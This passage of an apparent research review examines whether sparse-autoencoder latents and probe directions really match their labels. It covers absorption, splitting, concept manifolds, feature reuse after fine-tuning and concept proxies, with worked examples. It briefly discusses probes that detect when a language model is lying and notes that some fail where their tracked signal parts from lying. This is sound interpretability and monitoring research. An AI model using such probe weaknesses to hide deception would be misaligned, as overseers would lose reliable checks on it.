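The control suggests that random models score so well because many of their latents track individual tokens. Even with random weights, a model normally gives "coffee" the same starting list of numbers every time, and its layers preserve much of that regularity. An SAE can therefore find a latent that is active on "coffee", and "the word coffee" is an accurate label for it. Heap and colleagues checked how many different tokens each latent responded to. In the random models, most latents responded to only one or a few tokens at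 every layer. In the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if training had built more abstract features.

So a high score on a random model shows only that the label predicts where the latent is active. It doesn't show that the model learned the feature, uses it, or represents anything beyond the identity of a word. Latents in trained models aren't necessarily as shallow, since the two kinds of latent differ in their spread over tokens. But researchers had often concluded from a high average score that an SAE had found what the model learned, and this result rules out that inference.

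Steering may not fix this, even though no label can predict the effect of steering on a model that outputs gibberish. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the language model. According to Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, SAEs with encoders and decoders frozen at random values did about as well as fully trained ones at editing the model's behaviour and at sparse probing, which reads a known property from a few latents. Both tests begin with a concept and search the dictionary for latents that match it. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, that search may succeed even if the dictionary is arbitrary. In that case, success shows that the language model contains the information, but not that the SAE divides it up the way the model does.

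### Splitting and absorption

Even in a well-trained SAE, a latent's label can be only almost correct. Suppose a model has a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "snake", with perpendicular directions $s$ and $n$ of length 1. The activation for "snake" is $s + n$. A dictionary that contains $s$ and $n$ reconstructs it with two active latents, at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary that contains $s$ and $s + n$ reconstructs it just as exactly with only the $s + n$ latent, so the $s$ latent is inactive even though "snake" starts with S. Because $s + n$ has length $\sqrt{2}$, the penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$.

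Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "snake". *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al.) calls this feature absorption, because the more specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. The label "starts with S" would still fit every text that activates the latent, but anyone who used the latent to detect words starting with S would miss "snake". The usual labelling procedure is unlikely to catch this error because it starts from texts where the latent is active.

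Feature splitting is a related effect of dictionary size. Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the mid-sized one had two, and the largest had eleven. If the general latent disappears after splitting, a researcher who looks for "San Francisco" in the larger dictionary finds only narrower latents.

Peng and colleagues measured both effects for first letters, using SAEs trained on Google's Gemini embedding model. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of inputs that activated the latent for "a".

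| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of the missing cases. Each latent's direction combined its specific beginning with the general "a". The largest dictionary contained both the general latent and the specific ones.

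The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents per text as the largest, so size wasn't the whole explanation. A researcher can therefore create a hole in a latent by setting the limit on active latents too low, and there is no settled way to know the right limit in advance.

### Concepts with a shape

A different problem arises when a concept isn't a direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for days, years, ages, temperatures and colours. These lie along curves and surfaces, called manifolds, with similar values close together. The model appears to use these shapes. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of the related outputs changed smoothly.

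The toy case with "cat", "rain" and "Paris" shows why an SAE splits a circle into separate latents. Three directions 120 degrees apart can describe every point on a circle. But as with "cat in the rain", adding a latent that points halfway between two of them halves the penalty there. If the circle represents the days of the week, the dictionary with the lowest penalty has seven latents, one per day. Each would get an accurate label, such as "Wednesday", but nothing in the dictionary would show that Wednesday comes between Tuesday and Thursday.

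Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE and, for each curve, added latents one at a time to see how many were needed to reconstruct it. The number was well above what the shape required. On the curve for years, some latents tracked the final digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Individual latents covered overlapping stretches of the curve.

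Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this fragmentation explains three known problems. A curve can be cut into pieces in many equally good ways, so two SAEs may cut it differently. Steering with one piece pushes the activation off the curve, where the model's behaviour is unpredictable. A language model that labels one piece in isolation may assign it a meaning it doesn't have. All three explanations are plausible, but the experiments establish only that the fragmentation occurs, not how much it contributes to these problems.

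Their remedy was to search for groups of latents whose activity was strongly linked, either because they tended to be active together or because they excluded one another. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one that nobody had looked for, which tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was. Comparing the latents' directions worked much less well, since two latents on the same curve can point in different directions. The method is still unreliable when a latent belongs to more than one shape, but it implies that some labels should apply to a group of latents rather than to any single one.

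### Do different dictionaries agree?

If a latent reflects something in the model, another SAE trained on the same activations should learn it too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) showed that a latent learned with one random seed is often missing with another, even when nothing else about the training changes. If a latent appears with only one seed, its label may describe an accident of training.

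Peng and colleagues argue that much of this variation is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features. Their central result, the recovery principle, is that an SAE with too few latents should learn the most common features in its training data first. An SAE with $m$ latents recovers a feature if the feature's frequency is at least a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the $m$ most common. Rare features fall below that threshold, and SAEs can differ in how they handle them.

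The principle leads to three predictions, which they tested on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. The activations came from running two embedding models, Gemini's and Nvidia's Nemotron, on 90 million texts.

The first prediction was that many latents in a small SAE would reappear in every larger one, and the roughly 70% already mentioned did. The researchers counted two latents as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7, meaning an angle of up to about 45 degrees. When they compared what activated the latents instead of their directions, the figures were 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

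They also predicted that SAEs trained on different texts would share the features common in both. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across pairs of training sets. One matching direction separated Wikipedia-based data from everything else. For the baseline, principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the match rate never exceeded 15% and had a median of 1%. This shows that the overlap between SAEs isn't just a consequence of the texts being similar.

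Finally, they predicted that a large enough SAE would contain both general and specific features. On three sets of categories with known answers (word beginnings, places and species), the two largest SAE sizes gave the best match at every level of generality. The return of the "a" latent in the table is one example.

A larger dictionary can also improve the labels. One latent in the 4,096-latent SAE was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about the robots in the *Transformers* films, which no ordinary concept covers together. In the largest SAE, the films and the electrical devices had separate latents.

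These results suggest that the pessimistic reading of seed instability is too simple. Common features were more likely to persist than rare ones, so a label on a common latent probably deserves more trust. But the results come from embedding models, which don't generate text, and Peng and colleagues propose testing the activations inside ordinary language models next. The theory also assumes that the limit on active latents is set correctly and, for general and specific features, that the specific one is sometimes stronger. The second assumption matters for absorption because the combined direction $s + n$ can replace $n$ only if "starts with S" is always at least as strong as "snake". Otherwise, the remaining strength of $s$ would sometimes have to be negative.

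### What activates a latent and what it does

Persistence is a property of the dictionary, separate from whether a latent has a dependable effect on the output. The evidence for dependable effects is less encouraging. Ronge and colleagues note that in Templeton and colleagues' results, a latent's activation strength was a poor predictor of the effect of ablating it. They also cite Durmus and colleagues, who found in 2024 that latents with labels about discrimination could change discriminatory outputs, but not in a predictable direction.

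Hoang and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B, Google's small open model, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 latents each. They removed one latent at a time from up to 64 contexts in which it was active and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. If a latent has one consistent effect, these changes should follow the same pattern in every context and differ only in size.

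They studied two groups of latents, one from a task about which country a city is in and the other from tasks where the correct answer depends on the prompt, such as copying a random sequence, following a made-up rule or translating a word. Of the 10,632 city-task latents with enough data, 25 (about 0.2%) had a single consistent effect. Another 19% or so had effects with a simpler structure than pure scatter, usually spread over several directions. The other tasks gave 239 cases, counting a latent once for each task and SAE type it appeared in, and 3 of these had a single consistent effect.

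The model relied on some of the latents from the prompt-based tasks, although this reliance did not show up as a fixed effect on particular words. On a task that required the model to learn which words went with which label, removing nine of these latents together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

A latent that helps the model copy should raise the score of "apple" when the prompt contains "apple" and of "car" when it contains "car". The test would find no consistent pattern in that latent's effects, even though "copies an earlier word" could be a good label for it. The results therefore count more against the assumption that one latent gives one dependable control over the output than against the labels. They also come from one layer of a small model, and the method could not assign any pattern to many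 of the latents.

The gap between what activates a latent and what removing it does is harder to dismiss for latents about facts. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" latent might raise the scores of other countries in one sentence and shift the language in another. A researcher who knows only that the latent is active on France can't predict which will happen.

### Why a stable latent may still not match a concept

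Suppose a latent persists across dictionaries and has a dependable effect. It could still differ from the concept in its label. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, make the possible differences precise by treating a concept as the set of its cases and comparing that set with the texts or pictures that activate a latent. They distinguish three grades of match:

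- Detection requires the latent to be active on every case of the concept. It may be active on other things too.
- Separation also requires it to be inactive on everything else in the data examined.
- Approximation requires the boundary to fit outside those data as well, up to a small error.

The grades apply equally to a group of latents that must all be active at once. Checking only whether a latent detects a concept leads to mistakes about labels. In their example, three latents are active on every picture of a tiger, but one of them is also active on cars. A researcher who searches for "tiger" will find all three, and must check what else each one responds to in order to see that "tiger" is the wrong label for one of them.

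Some concepts can't be captured by a single latent in a standard SAE, or by a group of latents that must all be active, because of geometry. Each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so such a group can only pick out a convex region, one that contains every point between any two of its points. If a model stored temperature along a straight line, no such group could separate "extreme temperatures" from mild ones, because mild temperatures lie between hot and cold. The SAE could still have one latent for heat and another for cold, but a person would have to supply the idea that links them.

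The shop's classifier meets the separation criterion but fails the approximation one, because the knitted slippers are outside the catalogue. Training more SAEs on the catalogue would not expose the mistake, since a latent for knitted texture would probably reappear with every seed and dictionary size. Agreement between SAEs is evidence that a latent reflects a real regularity in the activations, but checking whether that regularity is the concept requires testing the latent on inputs outside the catalogue, such as the slippers.

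## Do language models reuse pretrained features for new tasks?

Language models reuse much of what they learned in pretraining, but a reused part can play a different role in the new task. An internal part of the model counts as reused if it is active in both tasks and removing or changing it hurts performance on both. Some parts, such as those that keep the output grammatical, pass this test trivially because nearly every task needs them. The informative parts are those that only some tasks share.

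### One set of attention heads for two tasks

The attention step in each layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head has its own weights, which determine which earlier tokens it takes information from and what it adds to the activation. Although a head isn't a feature, its weights are the same in every task, so a head that does the same work in two tasks probably reads and writes the same directions in both.

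*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early OpenAI model. In the first, the model completes a text about two people. For example, Matthew and Robert had fun at school, and the text breaks off after "Robert gave a ring to". The correct continuation is "Matthew", and the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name every time. In the second, the model has to give the colour of one object from a list, such as the pencil in a list of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. It got only 49.6% of these right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three colours.

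To find the important heads, the researchers replaced one head's output with its output on a different prompt and measured how much the right answer's lead shrank. They then worked backwards to find the heads that feed into those.

The model solved both tasks by finding a repeated word and using the repetition to choose which word to copy. "Robert" occurs twice in the first text, and a few "inhibition heads" steer the copying heads away from it, which leaves "Matthew". "Pencil" occurs twice in the second text, and "content gatherer heads" steer the copying heads towards the pencil's colour. Of the 32 heads that ranked in the top 2% for at least one task, 25 (78%) ranked there for both. Some pairs of tasks share almost no heads, such as the tasks of picking a greater number and picking a name in GPT-2 Small.

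The signal for a repeated word therefore passes both parts of the test, although it points away from the answer in the task with names and towards it in the task with colours. The label "repeated word" fits both tasks, but a researcher who had studied only the one with names might have labelled the signal "word to avoid".

A head can be active in a task without helping to solve it. The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their signal over right and wrong colours alike, and replacing their output slightly increased the right answer's lead. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the task with names, accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, so the model already had most of a working mechanism but was failing to reuse it properly.

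There is also evidence that a much larger model reuses individual features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The feature was also active in texts with no visible sum, such as a journal citation in which the year can be calculated from the journal's founding date and the volume number. Someone who had tested the feature only on arithmetic exercises would naturally label it "arithmetic exercises", which would be too narrow.

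### What fine-tuning builds on

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it could replace an old mechanism with a new one. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, using a task that requires a model to keep track of objects. A prompt places seven objects in seven lettered boxes, for example an apple in box F and a computer in box Q, and ends with "Box F contains the". The researchers compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations, and Goat and FLoat on arithmetic problems. None of the three was fine-tuned on the box task, but the two arithmetic models were much better at it than the original.

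In the original model, 72 attention heads were enough to do the task. These heads passed along the box's position in the list, rather than its name or contents as Prakash and colleagues had expected. The last group of heads used this position to look up the object. The fine-tuned models worked the same way.

The researchers then kept only these 72 heads in each model and replaced the output of every other head with its average:

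| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, original 72 heads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random sets of heads of the same size scored about zero. In the arithmetic models, the 72 heads alone did better than the whole original model, so fine-tuning must have improved the old mechanism. Fine-tuning also enlarged it. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the mechanism from scratch in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads in each, including roughly all of the original 72. "Enhances" is a fair word for this, but more than half of the heads in the larger mechanism were additions.

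The best evidence that the features themselves carried over is that Llama-7B performed better when the researchers copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the same places in it. Llama-7B's later layers had never trained on those activations, so they could only use them if fine-tuning had left the relevant directions roughly unchanged.

Newer work uses SAEs to look for changes in individual latents, which crosscoders can also do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 817 worked maths problems and ran the same SAE on layer 25 before and after. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most-changed latents to zero quickly ruined performance on a separate maths test, while zeroing randomly chosen latents had little effect.

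That comparison is weaker than it looks because most latents are inactive on any given text, so zeroing random ones changes almost nothing. Hoang and colleagues used a fairer control, zeroing latents that were about as active on maths as the changed ones.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also put worked maths solutions in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Of the 100 latents that changed most under prompting, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most under fine-tuning. A prompt can only activate features the model already has, so the overlap suggests that fine-tuning partly works by activating existing features more permanently. The researchers could also use the latents that changed under prompting to forecast the effects of fine-tuning. They scored each subject in a general knowledge and reasoning test by how strongly it involved those latents. In three models, these scores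 correlated above 0.7 with how much fine-tuning changed the model's results in each subject.

### Why activations barely move while latents switch

Overall measures of similarity can understate how much fine-tuning changes a model. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and measured the cosine similarity between its activations before and after. After training on MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the average similarity was 0.996 at layer 7 and 0.960 at layer 22 (of 26). But when Chopra ran both sets of activations through an SAE trained on the original model and compared the latent activations, the similarity was 0.874 at layer 7 and only 0.557 at layer 22. The other three tasks showed the same pattern, with latent similarities between 0.71 and 0.87 at layer 22.

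Both numbers can be right for two reasons. First, activations can share a large component across texts, which dominates the cosine. An SAE subtracts a fixed starting point before it computes its latents, which removes much of this shared component. Second, in the SAEs that Chopra used, a latent is exactly zero unless its value exceeds a learned threshold.

For example, suppose that activations have three numbers. The first is always 10, and the other two are the strengths of two features. Fine-tuning changes the activation for some text as follows:

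$$h = (10,\; 1,\; 0.4) \quad \longrightarrow \quad h' = (10,\; 0.4,\; 1)$$

The cosine between $h$ and $h'$ is $100.8 / 101.16 \approx 0.996$, the same as at layer 7. Suppose that the SAE subtracts $(10, 0, 0)$ and that each latent has a threshold of 0.5. The latents are then $(1, 0)$ before fine-tuning and $(0, 1)$ afterwards, so the cosine between the two lists is 0.

A cosine of 0.96 also leaves plenty of room for changes that matter. It corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, so the part of the new activation perpendicular to the old one is 28% as long as the activation itself.

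The thresholds can also exaggerate small changes. In the example, if the second feature had changed from 0.51 to 0.49, its latent would have switched off even though the feature had barely changed. Chopra didn't measure how many latents would switch after a random shift of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the fall to 0.557 reflects what the model learned.

Chopra also tried to identify the affected latents by pushing the original activations along the main directions of change and recording which latents switched. At layer 22, programming-related latents were the largest group for both MultiNLI and a set of school maths problems, although neither task involves code. Chopra suggests that fine-tuning repurposes these latents as general scaffolding for structured text, but the evidence is only four latents out of ten in one case and five out of twenty in the other, all labelled automatically.

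The paper also claims that training a model to refuse harmful requests acts unusually early in the network, because 30 latents switched at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the method keeps ten latents for every direction it flags as unusual, so these totals only reflect that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

### An old direction with a new effect

So far, the reused parts have mostly kept their function. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction whose effect changed. They studied backtracking, where a model reasoning step by step writes something like "Wait" and tries another approach. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version DeepSeek had fine-tuned to reason this way.

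The researchers collected reasoning texts from the fine-tuned model and had GPT-4o mark the places where it backtracked. They ran both models on these texts and computed a difference of means for each, which was the average activation shortly before backtracking minus the overall average. The best results came from layer 10 and from tokens 8 to 13 places before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence.

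Steering with these two directions gave a clear pattern:

- The direction from the original model made the fine-tuned model backtrack, about as effectively as the fine-tuned model's own direction did.
- Neither direction made the original model backtrack at any strength tested.

The cosine between the two directions was about 0.74, which would count as a match by Peng and colleagues' criterion for SAE latents. So the original model already had a direction very similar to the fine-tuned model's, but adding it to the original model had no such effect.

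This is possible because a direction has no effect on its own. Its effect depends on what the later layers do with it. Suppose that a unit in a later layer reads the activation with weights $r$ and raises the score of "Wait" in proportion to $r \cdot h$. Steering with $\alpha v$ changes this reading by

$$r \cdot (h + \alpha v) - r \cdot h = \alpha\,(r \cdot v)$$

In the original model, $r$ might be at right angles to $v$, so $r \cdot v = 0$ and steering has no effect on "Wait". If fine-tuning tilts $r$ until $r \cdot v = 0.5$, steering at strength 4 raises the reading by 2. The direction $v$ and the texts that activate it can stay the same.

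Ward and colleagues suspect that the direction previously stood for some more abstract concept that the two models use differently. It doesn't simply encode the word "Wait", since it gives no significant direct boost to that word's score. When the researchers measured how strongly the direction was present in ordinary reasoning texts, they found it nearly everywhere, including in many places where the model didn't backtrack, so "doubt" may not be the right label either. The model also sometimes backtracked without it. They concluded that the direction is probably one of several signals that together trigger backtracking.

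This is weaker evidence of reuse than the transplant in Llama-7B, by the test at the start of this section. Ward and colleagues showed that adding the direction can cause backtracking, but they didn't remove it to see whether the fine-tuned model needs it. They also studied only one pair of models, and adding random noise to the activations increased backtracking too, though much less. The result is still a problem for labels, because someone who had labelled the direction by steering the original model could not have predicted what it does after fine-tuning.

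*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) argues that the changes are much broader. It describes a model's reasoning as switching between a few hidden states, each with its own pattern for how activations change from one step to the next. In models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reasoning fine-tuning made the transitions between these states more distinct, which the paper interprets as a global reorganisation. The two accounts are compatible, since a model could keep most of its features and learn to use them in a different order. Transplanting the fine-tuned model's dynamics into the original model improved the original's performance on hard problems, which is some evidence for this.

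### Which feature gets reused?

When several features fit the training data, as knitted texture and sleeves both do in the shop's catalogue, which one a network uses depends on how well each feature predicts the answer and how easily the network can extract it.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What Shapes Feature Representations?*, separated these two factors with artificial data. In one experiment, they trained image classifiers on pictures in which two properties, such as shape and colour, both predicted the answer perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matched how easily a linear probe could read these properties from the network before training. Training sometimes made the less favoured property harder to read than it had been in the untrained network, even though it also predicted the answer perfectly.

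In another experiment, the researchers made the easier feature less reliable. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. A network could read the easy feature from the first half with a single weighted sum, while the hard feature, in the second half, required a nonlinear computation. The hard feature predicted the right answer 90% of the time, but the network already relied more on the easy feature when that feature did so only 80% of the time. The researchers measured this by testing the network on data in which only one of the two features was still informative.

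These were small networks and image classifiers that started from random weights. For a pretrained model, the relevant measure is how easy a feature is to read after pretraining. Lovering and colleagues tested this on language models in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021). They found that two quantities together helped predict which feature a model would use after fine-tuning: how easily a probe could extract the feature before fine-tuning, and how strongly the feature correlated with the right answer in the fine-tuning data.

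Fine-tuning data that favour the intended feature can help, but in the experiment with zeros and ones, the model still relied on a feature that was wrong twice as often.

### When does fine-tuning learn something new?

Three papers from 2026 explain mathematically when fine-tuning keeps inherited features and when it learns new ones. All three study networks far simpler than a language model, so they are useful for the mechanisms they identify.

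Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, use diagonal linear networks. The output of such a network is a weighted sum of the input features, and the weight of each feature is a product of a first-layer and a second-layer weight. After pretraining, they keep what the first layer has learned, reset the second layer and fine-tune until the training error is zero. When there are more features than examples, many solutions reach zero error. The theory identifies the one that training selects, which is the one with the lowest value of a certain penalty. If $p_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ after pretraining and $\beta_i$ is its weight after fine-tuning, two extreme cases of the penalty are

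$$\text{reuse: } \sum_i \frac{\beta_i^2}{|p_i|}, \qquad\qquad \text{new learning: } \sum_i |\beta_i|$$

The first makes a feature cheap if pretraining gave it a large weight. The second ignores pretraining and favours solutions with few features. (In a third case, the penalty is $\sum_i \beta_i^2$, which does neither.)

In the shop example, suppose that pretraining left a weight of 4 on knitted texture and 1 on sleeves, and that every sweater in the catalogue has both. To fit the catalogue, the two new weights only have to add up to 1. The reuse penalty $\beta_{\text{texture}}^2/4 + \beta_{\text{sleeves}}^2$ is lowest when the new weights are 0.8 for texture and 0.2 for sleeves. Nothing in the catalogue favours texture, so the preference comes entirely from pretraining. With these weights, a knitted slipper would score 0.8 out of 1 for being a sweater, because it has the texture but no sleeves.

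The size of the network's initial weights determines which penalty applies. Between the extremes, Anguita and colleagues describe the penalty with two exponents. The exponent of $\beta_i$ ranges from 2 down to 1, and values near 1 favour solutions with few features. The exponent of $p_i$ ranges from 0 down to −1, and values near −1 mean strong dependence on pretraining. For a task that needs only a few of the inherited features, the ideal exponents would be 1 and −1, but they prove that the two always sum to at least 1, so a network can't have the full benefit of both.

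The best compromise is often in between, and a network can reach it if its early layers start with relatively small weights. The researchers tested this in an image classifier that they pretrained on 98 kinds of picture and fine-tuned on two others. Smaller initial weights in the early layers improved the results, although the differences between individual settings weren't always consistent.

Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, study the same kind of network but start fine-tuning from the complete pretrained solution, without a reset. In the limit they consider, an inherited feature carries no penalty as long as its weight keeps the same sign, while a new feature carries a penalty of $|\beta_i|$. Fine-tuning therefore needs much less data. If a task depends on $s$ of $d$ features and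 pretraining has found all but $m$ of them, fine-tuning needs on the order of $s + m \log d$ examples. With 10,000 features, 20 of them relevant and 2 of those still missing, this is about 38, ignoring an unknown constant factor. Learning without the inherited features would take on the order of $s \log(d/s)$ examples, or about 124.

Declèves and colleagues prove that, with noisy data and a suitable stopping point, fine-tuning finds every relevant feature and adds no irrelevant ones. But because of the same asymmetry, irrelevant features inherited from pretraining can remain.

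In both of these models, the features are fixed and only their weights change. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, let the features change too. Their network has already learned $m$ features perfectly and has one spare unit with a very small weight and a random direction. The new task needs all $m$ of those features and one new one.

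They prove that the spare unit finds the new feature while the old ones stay in place, if the output weights train much faster than the hidden ones. A unit turns at a speed inversely proportional to its squared length, so a spare unit a tenth as long as the others turns 100 times as fast and can reach the new feature before the others have moved much. The number of examples needed grows with the input dimension $d$ but not with $m$, whereas learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of $m \times d$ examples. The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs, features at right angles to one another, and $d$ much larger than $m^2$.

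### Two kinds of distortion

Training all the layers at the same speed also changes the pretrained features. Kumar and colleagues described the problem this causes in *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). Full fine-tuning adapts the features to the new training data and fits the output layer to them. The features may change very differently on unfamiliar inputs, and the output layer then no longer suits them. Training only the output layer avoids this, but the model can't learn features it lacks. Kumar and colleagues proposed training the output layer first and then the whole network.

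Boursier and Flammarion measured this distortion in a simulation with 20 inherited features. After fine-tuning, they refitted only the output weights to the old task and recorded the remaining error, which should be close to zero if the old features are intact. The error stayed near zero when the output weights had trained much faster than the hidden ones. Full fine-tuning and Kumar and colleagues' two-step method both distorted the features substantially. In this setting, training the output layer first only delays the damage, because the output weights that work best without the new feature are no longer right once the network starts to learn it.

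This geometric distortion is separate from distorted meaning, which is a mismatch between a feature and the concept it is named after. Measuring geometric distortion requires no label, only a comparison with the feature's earlier state. The shop's feature for knitted texture could stay in place during fine-tuning and still be a poor match for "sweater". A feature can also move far and keep its meaning if the later layers adjust to read it in its new position. The backtracking example involves a third kind of change, in a direction's effect. Adding the original model's direction was enough to trigger the new behaviour, so measuring how far features had moved would have missed this change.

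## What does successful transfer show about a feature's meaning?

A feature that works on a new task must track something that the old and new tasks have in common, but that may not be the concept in the feature's label. Researchers have studied this most closely for probes meant to detect when a language model is lying. Some of these probes transferred almost perfectly to new kinds of lie, but failed on cases where whatever they were tracking did not coincide with lying.

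### The argument from transfer

Freiesleben argues that pretrained image classifiers must have learned at least some patterns that are robust and useful across problems. Fine-tuning them gives excellent results even with little new data. If they had learned only spurious features, such as background colours, those features would be useless in the new task.

When a whole network transfers, the useful features may not include the one a researcher has labelled. Transfer is stronger evidence of a feature's meaning when a single feature transfers without further training, and the evidence gets stronger as the new data become more varied. Suppose the shop's "sweater" feature also picks out sweaters in a competitor's catalogue, holiday photographs and a museum's inventory. These collections have different photographers, lighting and backgrounds, so if the feature were detecting a quirk of the first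 catalogue, that quirk would have to recur in all of them by coincidence.

But the shop's feature could pass all of these tests even though it tracks knitted texture, because most sweaters in museums and holiday photographs are knitted too. Freiesleben concludes only that the features are reliable and general, and adds that a network might still have learned only concepts that people don't use.

### Reliable features that people don't use

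The classic evidence for such features is the 2019 work by Ilyas and colleagues on the patterns that cause errors such as mistaking a panda for a gibbon. Freiesleben notes that these patterns often predict the class in new natural pictures too. He suggests that people ignore the typical texture of a sweater because other features are more predictive and easier to recognise from a distance. A transfer test can't distinguish such a feature from a familiar one, since both predict the class in new pictures.

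A feature that transfers can still differ from the human concept, and the difference can show up when features conflict or when someone acts on the prediction. If part of a picture has a gibbon-like texture but the animal is shaped like a panda, a person goes by the shape, which the classifier that mistook a panda for a gibbon did not do. Freiesleben also describes a lending model in which buying a bird could make an applicant eligible for a loan. People with more pets may well be more likely to repay, and a feature for pets would then transfer to any group of applicants where this holds. But a person who has the concept knows that buying a bird doesn't make anyone more creditworthy.

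*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) gives a definition that fits these cases. Part of a network is a functional concept proxy for a set of tasks $T$ if it plays the same causal role as a concept in every task in $T$, but not in at least one task outside $T$. The causal role of "dog", for example, includes leading someone to point out a dog and to expect that it might sit when told to.

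An automatic door with an electric eye is about the simplest case. Boge grants that it presumably has a functional proxy for "person", though only because its designers built it in. The door opens for people in an office and would do the same in a hospital or supermarket, but it would also open for an empty shopping trolley. Moving the door from the office to the hospital adds a task to $T$, but doesn't show that there are no tasks outside $T$.

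Boge argues that the networks of the time had only proxies for concepts, partly because concepts can form new connections. A student who at first knows only that "epigenetics" sounds like "genetics" can gradually link it to diabetes and antibiotics. He says that training a network to minimise one predefined error is arguably not enough to produce this flexibility. That seems less convincing for language models, since predicting varied text rewards learning many connections between subjects. However, the definition doesn't depend on this argument.

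A proxy can also be better than any concept people have. Boge allows that a network may succeed at a task where people fail, and he calls this the "Actually Smart Hans Problem", after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language. In Boge's version, the network has found something real in the data that nobody has a concept for. Transfer would then be strong evidence that the feature is reliable, but any familiar label for it would still be wrong.

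### How a proxy passes a transfer test

A small calculation shows how a proxy can transfer almost perfectly. It uses Freiesleben's example of basketballs that are the only orange objects in a set of pictures, but with a few exceptions added. Let $c$ be 1 if a picture contains a basketball and −1 if it doesn't, and let $s$ be 1 if it contains something orange and −1 if it doesn't. The network stores both:

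$$x = c\,v_c + s\,v_s$$

Suppose that half the pictures contain a basketball and that the correlation between $c$ and $s$ is 0.9. Then $c$ and $s$ agree in 95% of pictures, and the other 5% show, for example, blue basketballs or pumpkins. Suppose also that $v_c$ and $v_s$ are at right angles and that $v_s$ is twice as long as $v_c$, so the network stores colour more strongly.

A researcher looks for a "basketball" direction by taking the difference of means. In pictures with a basketball, $s$ is 0.9 on average, so the average activation is $v_c + 0.9\,v_s$. In the other pictures it is the negative of that. The difference is

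$$w = 2(v_c + 0.9\,v_s)$$

If $v_c$ has length 1 and $v_s$ has length 2, the probe's score for a picture is

$$w \cdot x = 2c + 7.2s$$

The colour term always outweighs the basketball term. An orange basketball scores 9.2, a blue one −5.2 and a pumpkin 5.2. With a cut-off at zero, the probe classifies 95% of ordinary pictures correctly but misclassifies every picture where $c$ and $s$ disagree.

Its accuracy on a new task depends only on how often colour and basketballs go together there:

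| Pictures in the new task | Correlation of $c$ and $s$ | A probe that reads only $c$ | The difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as before | 0.9 | 100% | 95% |
| Every basketball is orange and nothing else is | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Colour has nothing to do with basketballs | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Only blue basketballs and orange objects that aren't basketballs | −1 | 100% | 0% |

The AUROC looks even better than the accuracy on the original mixture, at 0.9975, because a pumpkin's score of 5.2 still ranks below an orange basketball's 9.2, but it is 0 on the pictures in the last row.

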